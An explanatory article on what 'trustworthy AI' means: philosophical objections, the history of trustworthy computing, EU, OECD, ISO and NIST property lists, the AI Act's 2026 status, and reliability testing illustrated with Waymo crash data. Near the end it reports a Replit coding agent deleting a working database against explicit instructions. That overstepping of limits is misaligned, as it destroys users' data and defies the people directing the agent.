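# Broad and narrow definitions of trustworthy AI in engineering: reliability, safety and human-centred design

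## What trust and trustworthiness mean in computing

Engineers, companies and governments call AI systems trustworthy when people have good reason to depend on them, but agree on little else about the term. Under a narrow definition, a system is trustworthy if it performs well, chiefly by working as intended and doing no harm in use. A broad definition adds ethical, legal and social conditions, such as fairness, accountability and benefit to society.

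Suppose a recruiter uses a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A recruiter who asks whether the program is trustworthy probably wants to know whether it works, meaning whether the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job and whether the same application gets the same rank each time. An applicant is more likely to be asking whether it does harm, for instance by marking women down. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2021) counts better recruitment among the promises of AI and biased corporate recruiting tools among its failures. A trade union might ask who controls the program, meaning who chose the criteria, who can overrule a ranking and who answers for a wrong one.

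Some people would ask whether an employer should use such a program at all, which testing the rankings cannot settle. Lawmakers sometimes decide that a kind of system should not be used. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes how the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems by risk. Companies could sell high-risk systems, including employment software, if they met requirements on data, testing and human oversight. The proposal would ban systems with which public authorities score citizens on their social behaviour.

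### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome matters and is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify such trust, whether or not anyone feels it. Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without trust.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that psychologists and philosophers largely agree that trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing the attitude is about. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues published an influential psychological model that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. These roughly mean competence at the task, goodwill toward the person who trusts, and adherence to principles that person accepts. The model also treats risk as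 essential to trust, because people with nothing to lose can cooperate without trusting anybody. Peters and Visser (2023) apply this point to machines in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*.

Reliance without trust is common. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers use AI coding assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. Some studies measure trust by how often developers accept the code an assistant suggests, and several of these studies have co-authors from companies that stand to gain from wider use of the tools. Acceptance is a poor measure of trust because a developer short of time may accept a suggestion she has no faith in. The acceptance rate measures reliance, and does not show whether that reliance was wise.

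Trust can also be misplaced. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, discuss deep-learning classifiers that tell cancerous skin lesions from benign ones. In tests, these systems match human specialists and in many cases beat them, so a doctor who has read the results has grounds for trusting one. But some of the classifiers do significantly worse on dark skin, a risk that arises when the training and test images include too few dark-skinned patients. The doctor's trust is misplaced for these patients, even though the test results were genuine and the doctor was not careless. Philosophers call such trust justified, because evidence supports it, but not well-grounded, because it does not match what the system can do.

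If the same classifier is right more often than a particular dermatologist on lighter-skinned patients, and she still overrules it on them, her distrust is unwarranted. Peters and Visser cite an older finding by Lee and Moray that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, which suggests that an expert who overrates her own skill will fail to use a good system. Automation researchers call her error "disuse" and call excessive reliance "misuse".

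A campaign to raise trust would help with the dermatologist but make things worse for the dark-skinned patient. Peters and Visser therefore want designers to cultivate some distrust alongside trust, and pass on suggestions such as showing users examples of a system's failures and its past performance. Explanations of a system's output, which many researchers expected to increase trust, have had mixed effects in experiments. One likely reason is that a good explanation sometimes exposes a fault, in which case the designer should want trust to fall.

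### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call AI trustworthy at all. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, belonged to the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which call for trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. When the guidelines came out, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)," he wrote in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also worried that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

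Zanotti and colleagues set out the reasoning as a short argument:

1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations, toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

This means that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems, just as colour words do not apply to numbers. Zanotti and colleagues accept the premise that current AI systems lack motives and obligations, and leave aside what future systems might be like.

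The case against calling AI trustworthy rests mostly on the claim that trustworthiness requires motives or obligations. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces this claim to philosophers such as Annette Baier, who observed in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance, as on a shelf, can only be disappointed. Mark Ryan reviewed the available theories of trust in 2020 and found that AI fails those that require goodwill or moral commitment. AI can satisfy a theory that treats trust as a calculated prediction, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance and prefers the term "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She argues that trust holds between peers, which people and AI systems are not, and that when a system causes damage we need to be able to hold the humans behind it accountable, as we do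 with carmakers.

One reply accepts most of this and holds that the trust is placed in people. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it, and "trusting an AI system" is shorthand of the same kind. This keeps responsibility with people who can bear it. It also changes what an inspector has to examine, which for the applicant-ranking program would include the vendor's hiring data, testing and handling of complaints. The reply leaves a gap, because a conscientious vendor can still release a bad model.

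Other philosophers redefine trust so that it can apply to machines. Ferrario and colleagues hold that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when willing to rely on it without gathering further information about what it can do. Their definition does not depend on motives. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that relying on a system without monitoring it is enough for trust, and they object that such a definition cannot accommodate fairness or respect for people's autonomy. They propose treating trust in AI and trust in people as two notions with a common core. In both, the person who trusts is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome, and the trusted party must be reliable. Trust in people also requires something like goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in AI also requires ethically relevant features such as fairness and transparency.

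The case for the term "trustworthiness" is practical, since the European guidelines need a word that covers more than performance. A sceptic could accept every requirement in the guidelines and still ask why people can't demand fairness and transparency under their own names. Zanotti and colleagues concede that a different word could be used, and for an engineer the choice matters little. Responsibility is a more serious concern. A rejected applicant needs a company to complain to, but Freiman warns that people who call machines trustworthy may end up assigning responsibility to something that cannot be held responsible.

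### How engineers came to use the word

Urquhart and colleagues quote the computer scientist Brian Randell, who, in work on dependable computing, described a trustworthy system as one where "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". This definition avoids the dispute because it does not require a machine to have goodwill, and Metzinger could accept it.

The wider use of the term owes most to *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a study by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies. Wing, who was one of its reviewers, credits the study with laying the foundations of trustworthy computing. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency sponsored it when telephone, banking, power and transport services were coming to depend on computer networks. The committee, chaired by Fred Schneider of Cornell University, wrote that a trustworthy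 networked system "does what people expect it to do—and not something else", despite disruption from its environment, mistakes by users and operators, and attacks.

In January 1990 a programming error in AT&T's switching software caused a nine-hour outage that blocked an estimated five million calls. In July 1997 an operator at Network Solutions installed a corrupted database and cut off access to roughly a million internet sites.

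The committee listed six dimensions of trustworthiness: correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. Each already had its own specialists, and the committee chose "trustworthiness" partly because every existing technical term reflected one group's priorities. It also wanted to stop engineers from improving one quality by weakening another. For instance, copying a component onto several machines makes a service more reliable but gives an attacker more places to break in. Refusing everyone access protects confidential data but makes the system useless.

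Two of the committee's observations are important for AI. First, a system built entirely from trustworthy components may still not be trustworthy. Second, testing can reveal a flaw but cannot show that no flaws remain, and every method of assurance depends on the designers knowing what "correct" means before and during development, which the committee called unrealistic. The committee itself was inconsistent on this point. In the executive summary a trustworthy system does "what is required", but in the introduction it does what people expect. A requirement can be written down and checked, whereas expectations differ from person to person, and for the ranking program the employer's may well conflict with the applicants'.

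Microsoft took the idea into industry. The security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that two computer worms, CodeRed and Nimda, had hit the company's products in 2001, and some customers were reconsidering its web-server software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, sent all full-time staff a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" its highest priority. In Microsoft's online copy of the memo, Gates defines this as computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". He wrote that developers who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem should fix the problem.

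Gates's memo listed availability, security and privacy as the three key aspects of trustworthiness. The four pillars that writers often credit to the memo came from Craig Mundie, a senior executive who reported to Gates. According to Howard, Mundie had proposed security, privacy, reliability and business practices in the weeks before the memo. By the memo's first anniversary, Microsoft (2003) was calling the fourth pillar "business integrity". Cherry (2004), in *Business Integrity*, explained that this pillar concerns whether a government, company or customer can trust Microsoft itself, and that the framework used for the other pillars did not suit it. An engineer can redesign software to crash less often, but customers judge a company's integrity from every dealing they have with it.

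Outsiders were wary. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) mocked Gates for citing a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, when Microsoft had made the change only after years of public embarrassment. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) was calmer, and argued that trust has to be earned and that progress toward trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on performance or features.

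Research money followed. The US National Science Foundation ran a series of programmes on the subject from 2001. After two decades of this work, Wing could sum up trustworthy computing in six overlapping properties:

- Reliability: the system does what it should.
- Safety: it harms nobody.
- Security: attackers find it hard to break into or disrupt.
- Privacy: it keeps personal data, and who people are, from being exposed.
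- Availability: it is running whenever people want to use it.
- Usability: people can operate it without difficulty.

Unlike the 1999 list, Wing's has no separate headings for correctness and survivability, lists availability separately from security, and includes usability. Business integrity is no longer included, so the list contains no direct judgement of the company. For AI, Wing adds a longer list that includes fairness and accountability.

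### Three questions to ask of a definition

"Broad" and "narrow" can each describe several things, and three questions help to keep them apart.

Wing's six properties concern how a system behaves in use. A definition that adds conditions such as fairness or benefit to society is broader in the properties it covers.

Accounts of trustworthiness differ in whose interests they count. Gates wrote about customers. For the ranking program, the customer is the employer, and the applicant is neither a customer nor a user, so a vendor could satisfy every customer and still treat applicants badly. IZEW's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI Ethics*, a review of about 120 guidelines, found that those from companies and business associations tend to stress the trust of clients, consumers and users, while others address the public or society as a whole. The proposed AI Act addresses risks to people's health,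 safety and fundamental rights, whether or not they are customers.

Judgements of trustworthiness may concern a model, a whole system, an organisation or an effect on society. Ryan, as Freiman reports, found that the European guidelines direct trust at the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the sociotechnical system, which means the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Ben Shneiderman's recommendations for human-centred AI also cover teams, companies and outside overseers, as well as software. Metzinger's worry that people will misuse robust tools also concerns what is being judged, because a model can pass every test and still serve a harmful purpose.

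A definition of trustworthiness can cover a broad system but a narrow set of properties, or the reverse. The National Research Council committee counted users, operators and procedures as part of the system, but the properties it asked for were mostly technical. Microsoft's fourth pillar extended the judgement to the company, still from the customer's point of view. A vendor today might test its ranking model for fairness, robustness and a dozen other properties, then sell it to an employer whose recruiters never open an application ranked below the top ten. The vendor's list of properties would be broad, but its tests would cover only the model and miss the recruiters' habit.

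## How standards and policy documents turn trustworthiness into lists of properties

Before anyone can test a program for trustworthiness, someone has to break trustworthiness into properties, turn each property into a requirement, choose how to measure it and decide what result is good enough. For the program that ranks job applicants, "transparency" might become a requirement to tell applicants that software ranked them, which an inspector could easily check. It might also become a requirement to tell each rejected applicant why they were rejected, which is harder to meet and check because people disagree about what counts as an explanation. A vendor that met only the first requirement could still list "transparency" as satisfied.

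Since 2019 several public bodies have published lists of properties. They have made much less progress on measurements and pass marks.

### Four lists and their tests

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines, written by an expert group, ask for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. They derive seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. The guidelines use "robust" more broadly than engineers do, to describe a system that is accurate, reliable and hard to attack, and that also supports a well-functioning society.

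The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five of them are meant for the people who build and run AI, and the first of these five concerns benefits to people and the planet.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, which two international standards bodies published in 2022, applies to technology in general. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, whereas the National Research Council committee had wavered in 1999 between people's expectations and stated requirements. The ISO/IEC definition doesn't specify whose expectations count when they conflict, and a poor system can meet it if stakeholders expect little.

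The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for companies to use voluntarily. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

A property has an accepted test if specialists agree how to measure it for a given task and set of conditions, though deciding which properties qualify is partly a matter of judgement. Accuracy has one, since a tester can compare a program's answers with known correct ones. Accepted tests cover only part of security and privacy. A tester can count how often a known attack succeeds, but not how often an attack nobody has thought of would. Fairness has many tests, and specialists have not settled on one, even though the same program can pass one and fail another.

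| Document | What trustworthiness means | Items with an accepted test, at least in part | Items without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | AI is lawful, ethical and robust | Technical robustness and safety (in part); privacy and data governance (in part) | Human agency and oversight; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
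| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | AI respects human rights and democratic values, and follows five principles | Robustness, security and safety (in part); privacy (in part) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | A thing can meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Accuracy; reliability; usability; robustness, resilience, security and authenticity (in part) | Accountability; controllability; quality; safety; transparency |
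| NIST framework (2023) | AI has seven characteristics, in a balance that suits its use | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient (in part); privacy-enhanced (in part) | Safe; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; fair, with harmful bias managed |

Most of the items that have tests appeared on lists for trustworthy computing before anyone drew up a list for AI. The items that make a definition broad, such as accountability and benefit to society, mostly have no test. A company can therefore adopt a broad list but check only the narrower set of items that have tests.

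An item on these lists can be useful even if there is no test for it. An inspector can check that a vendor has named someone to answer complaints, even if no measurement shows that complaints get a fair hearing. Even when an item has an accepted test, the test can be hard to apply. An employer that uses a program to rank job applicants never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, so nobody can fully measure the program's accuracy.

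### Five meanings in one phrase

Charlotte Stix, a researcher in AI policy, argued in 2022 that "trustworthy AI" merges at least five meanings:

- people trust the technology to work properly and safely;
- the technology deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it;
- those people regard it as trustworthy;
- those people experience it as trustworthy;
- the technology deserves everyone's trust.

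A polished screen and a score presented with confidence might make a hiring program seem trustworthy to a recruiter, whether or not its rankings are any good. A program that reliably finds people who do well in the job could also deserve the recruiter's trust but not that of the applicants it wrongly screens out. Like Freiman, Stix worries that the phrase "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility from people to machines. She would rather ask for systems that are legal and robust and that work as expected.

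Stix also complains that the phrase has lost content as it has spread. The OECD's principles match many of the European requirements but not their full scope. The G20 countries adopted the OECD's principles in 2019 and called for trustworthy AI without defining it. A 2020 US executive order used "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title but did not develop the concept. A joint EU-US statement on trade and technology referred to the OECD's principles, although the EU had a fuller definition of its own. Stix suggests, not very seriously, adding a trademark sign to the original. No law restricts who may call a product trustworthy, so a company can benefit from the reputation of the European guidelines without following them.

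It is harder to show that the later documents derive from the European ones. Stix found a distinct rise in American use of the term after the expert group released its draft, but she concedes that US officials may have chosen it independently.

She nonetheless considered the EU the only governmental body, at the time she wrote, to have broken its preferred term down into clear, identifiable and verifiable requirements. The requirements are clear and identifiable enough for a critic to point to one and say that a company has ignored it. But "verifiable" is too generous, because an assessor could verify that a company has considered the ranking program's effect on society but has no agreed way to verify that the effect is good.

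### What governments and researchers emphasise

A list of properties has little effect on engineering unless researchers work on those properties. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared 322,209 research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. To select the research papers, they used software to identify about 2.3 million AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, then kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one of twelve terms, mostly from NIST's framework, such as "fairness", "robustness" or "safety".

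The policy documents consistently used six terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Researchers had different priorities, with accountability among the most frequent terms in policy and the least used in research. Toney-Wails and her co-authors still found broad agreement on what the terms mean, and thought governments and researchers could overcome the remaining differences.

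Their own examples suggest this is optimistic. All five countries wanted AI to be explainable or understandable, but disagreed about who should get the explanation. Japan left that to be settled case by case. Australia named users, creators, lawyers and the public, while the UK included auditors and the staff whose decisions a system supports. An explanation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a rejected job applicant, so two vendors could meet the same requirement with different products.

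The word counts also need careful interpretation, because engineers use "reliable" and "safe" in many papers that have little to do with trustworthiness, but rarely use "accountability" incidentally. Toney-Wails and colleagues left out "valid" and "accurate" as too general, and did not search for "privacy", one of the six terms that governments shared. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers papers only up to 2021, before chatbots came into wide use.

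Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, read far fewer papers much more closely. They searched two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), and found 235 full papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness". They kept the 43 that contributed to understanding whether a system is trustworthy. Three of the researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers, then discussed their disagreements and refined the categories. Their agreement score rose from 0.62 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

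They compared each paper with the dimensions of trustworthiness they drew from the ISO standard. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Controllability appeared in five, and resilience, robustness and security in four each. Safety, reliability and usability appeared in only three each.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that research on trustworthy AI is too technical, concentrating on attributes such as reliability, robustness and fairness at the expense of social and ethical considerations. Their counts are evidence against this, since reliability and safety rank near the bottom across the 43 papers. Transparency again came first among the values the papers were meant to promote, with 26 papers, followed by fairness with 19 and accountability with 12.

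The conclusion has some support. A paper on transparency can be highly technical, for instance if it proposes a new algorithm for explaining a model's output, and a count of topics does not show how a paper treats them. "Accuracy" also occurs often in the full texts. And the reviewers' complaint is partly about who gets to decide what counts as trustworthy and whose harms matter, which their list of dimensions could not capture. But the reviewers drew their sample from conferences devoted to ethics, so it cannot show what AI engineers in general neglect.

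The numbers support a different criticism much better, which is that most of the papers don't check whether systems have the stated properties, social or technical. The review defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a system has these properties, and validation as confirming this under real conditions of use. Of the 43 papers, 34 made no explicit attempt at either. (The review's discussion puts this at "nearly half", but 34 is almost four-fifths.) Five of the remaining nine used surveys, which can show that people trust a system more after reading an explanation, but not whether they should.

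### What European law asks for in late 2026

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned much of the European list into law. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how the Act converts the seven requirements into duties for providers of high-risk systems. As in the 2021 proposal, recruitment software counts as high-risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. The vendor of the ranking program will have to manage risks throughout its life, control the quality of training and test data, and keep technical documentation and logs. The vendor must also give employers instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

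Ferrario and Hatherley argue that these duties add up to "correct functioning" in a particular context, which the law uses as a stand-in for trustworthiness. This is narrower than the 2019 definition. None of the duties requires the vendor to show that the program benefits society or the environment. Fairness no longer has its own heading and is covered mainly by duties to look for and correct bias.

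The Act also treats trustworthiness as a quality that a system can lose. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. But suppose the vendor retrains the ranking program, and an application that came fifth last month now comes fortieth. If the original assessment allowed for such retraining, the Act does not require a new one, and the recruiter may never learn what changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose requiring providers to tell users about changes beyond certain thresholds, so that users don't get a notice for every update.

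None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers cited delays with standards and national authorities. If a model is already on the market when the duties begin, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The vendor of the ranking program therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

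The missing standards matter because they would supply the measurements and pass marks. Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially listed "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

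EN 18286 is the only standard approved under the AI Act so far, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026. It covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures for governing, documenting and controlling how the provider develops and maintains AI. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard "changes everything". The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft it, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as a way of turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

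EN 18286 extends the definition in one respect, by making the company itself subject to inspection. But an inspector can confirm that the vendor has a sound procedure for testing its data without learning whether the program ranks people well. The first official test under Europe's trustworthy-AI law covers management, and the standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging are not yet available.

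The bodies that write those standards will decide much of what trustworthiness means in practice, such as how much accuracy is enough. The process has drawn criticism for its secrecy, and the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to ensure that these bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

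The Omnibus also changed what the Act covers:

- It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It can also catch a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This adds a judgement about purpose, because an app built to undress people in photographs is illegal however reliably it works.
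- It lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when no other data will do. An employer can now do this as well as the vendor. The change makes fairness easier to test but does not oblige anyone to test it.
- It weakens the duty to train staff. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding, with no guaranteed level. This takes something away from the human side of the definition.
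- It narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside some products counts as high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer has a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the postponement leaves those requirements largely intact. This criticism does not apply to the new ban, which forbids a kind of product outright.

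### New words at NIST

Changes in the United States have mostly concerned vocabulary and testing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. This would reduce the framework's coverage of social issues and leave the technical characteristics unchanged, though it might also narrow what fairness covers.

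In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). These grades help assess the characteristic "valid and reliable", but they cannot establish whether anyone is accountable for a model.

In the autumn of 2026 NIST began to write "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, lists super intelligence with cybersecurity and privacy among the fields that technology risk managers have to cover. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems, which it now calls "SI systems". The 2025 edition was part of a series named "Trustworthy and Responsible AI". On 9 December NIST (2026) published a draft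 "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment, to succeed the 2023 framework. The draft keeps the same four functions.

The new name adds no property to the definition, but it makes the definition's scope less clear. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A program that ranks job applications does not fit that description, but its vendor would presumably still be expected to use the draft, since it is meant to replace the AI framework. For now, version 1.0, with its seven characteristics, remains NIST's finished text.

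## Reliability: defining failure and measuring how often it happens

A system is reliable if it performs its intended function consistently, for a stated period and under stated conditions. To measure reliability, engineers must first decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

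A system's measured reliability depends on the definition of failure. The vendor of the program that ranks job applicants could define failure as a crash, as giving the same application two different ranks, or as screening out someone who would have done the job well. If the program crashes once a year and screens out good applicants every day, the vendor could truthfully report excellent reliability under the first definition or terrible reliability under the third.

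Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover both the result and how a system reaches it. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the AI system reached it through an action it had no authority to take, or through reasoning that does not support the answer. A system that recognised it lacked grounds for an answer and passed the case to a person would have succeeded by their definition. A system can also fail without any of its parts breaking. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

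The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. For the ranking program, it might be English-language applications for office jobs at one employer, so the claim would not cover applications for nursing posts. Evidence for the claim comes from tests before release and records of use afterwards. This evidence applies only while the system and its envelope stay materially the same.

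### Why accuracy is not enough

Reliability engineers write R(t) for the probability that a system works without failure from the start until time t, under the stated conditions. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt). Time can also be measured in miles for a car, or in number of uses for software that people use on request. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A program that fails on average once in 100 uses has about a 37% chance of running 100 times without a failure.

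AI developers more often report average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Average accuracy does not give R(t). Suppose two ranking programs both handle 99% of test applications correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them only on scanned documents. The second program could run for years without a failure at an employer that never receives scans, but it would fail constantly at one that receives only scans. The average also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. Pan and colleagues conclude that average accuracy measures what a system is capable of, not how dependably it will perform in use.

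### The arithmetic of testing

Running a program many times without a failure is evidence that failures are rare. To claim with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05 is 2,995, so she needs about 3,000 trials. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, she needs about 3 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate. If one trial fails, she needs roughly 4,700 trials in total to support the claim of less than 1 in 1,000.

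The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Three thousand lightly edited copies of one application reveal little more than the original did.
- The trials resemble real use. A program that passes on tidy, complete applications may still fail on the ones that people actually send.
- The tester notices every failure. She will notice a crash, but probably not the rejection of someone who would have done the job well.
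- The program stays the same throughout.

A model update breaks the last assumption. Pan and colleagues say that when a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, engineers must retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. On a strict reading, this resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. Engineers can keep the evidence for any part of a system that they can show the update did not affect, but this is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one kind of error may also change other answers. If the vendor retrains its ranking program every month and an employer receives 2,000 applications a month, ordinary use at that employer will never supply 3,000 trials of any one version.

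Independence also matters when one AI system checks another's work. If each misses 1 error in 100, and they err independently, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers cannot safely multiply the two miss rates.

Testing alone cannot practically establish the most demanding reliability claims. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as a model for AI. Demonstrating it by failure-free operation would take about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse how each part could fail, and sometimes prove mathematically that a design has a given property.

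### Evidence from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have some of the best reliability data of any AI system, because companies log both the failures and the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 "disengagements", in which a test car left self-driving mode, that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Comparing the companies fairly requires the mileage as well as the counts. Waymo reported the most disengagements, 224, but had the lowest rate of the four, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, because it had driven much further. Pony AI reported the fewest, 43, at a rate of 0.225.

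Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this from no change once they allowed for how unevenly the events were spread over time.

A disengagement is a questionable definition of failure. It counts a cautious test driver who takes over unnecessarily, and it misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. Waymo, which now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, compares crashes instead. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts every crash at the given level of severity, whoever was at fault:

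| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

If these rates stay constant, we can convert them into values of R(t). A Waymo car has about a 94% chance of driving 100,000 miles without being in a crash that injures someone, compared with about 69% for a human driver on the same streets.

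Crash rates also depend on where and in what conditions cars drive. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the national average would mean little. Waymo adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

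In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It is more careful when describing its methods, and concedes that no perfect comparison between human and automated driving exists. The figure for all injuries depends on an estimate that about 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, though without this correction Waymo's rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot compare its crash rate with theirs.

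The difference in serious crashes is still too large for these doubts to account for. The published rates imply that Waymo's cars were in three such crashes, and that human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo analyses the data itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than the average driver on those streets.

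Waymo's data do not yet support a separate claim about deaths, and the company says it has driven too few miles to make one. Even if there had been no fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, we could infer only that they happen less than once in 90 million miles.

The record also combines many versions of the software, and strictly speaking, a new release starts with no miles. To show from its own record, with 95% confidence, that it does better than human drivers, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Waymo earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace the whole fleet would need less than four weeks, but few other users of AI could gather evidence so fast.

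### Twelve measures for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions, often using software tools. In one well-known failure, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it. Agents have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage. According to Pan and colleagues, nobody yet keeps a public record of both agent failures in the field and the amount of use, which might be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls. Lists of incidents exist, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how much the agents were used.

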